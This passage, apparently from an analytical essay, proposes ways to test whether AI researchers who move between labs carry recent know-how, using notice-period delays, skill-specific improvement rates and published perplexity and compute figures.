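Google DeepMind's notice periods create a natural experiment, because they make researchers wait before joining a new lab, while people leaving Californian companies can start at once. Waiting makes researchers' knowledge older but doesn't make them less able. If recruits who had waited helped their new labs much less than equally able recruits who had not, that would be strong evidence that recent know-how matters. If they helped just as much, ability would be the better explanation.

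Researchers could also compare how quickly a single lab's models improve at different skills. If recruits carry know-how, the skills they worked on should improve first, while money and compute should improve all skills. Muse Spark partly fits this, since it added reasoning, which several of Meta's recruits had worked on at OpenAI. But Meta could have learned how to do that from DeepSeek, so the test would be more convincing for a skill whose training methods nobody had published.

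More disclosure would help most. OpenAI has proposed that developers compare themselves by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is equivalent to pretraining loss. If labs published that figure and their training compute, outsiders could calculate a residual for pretraining alone, which post-training and benchmark targeting would affect much less. Microsoft's AI chief objects that the labs' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Part of the difficulty is that labs divide text into tokens differently and may have trained on some of the test text. An outside body could reduce both problems by testing every model on the same new text and scoring the results per character.
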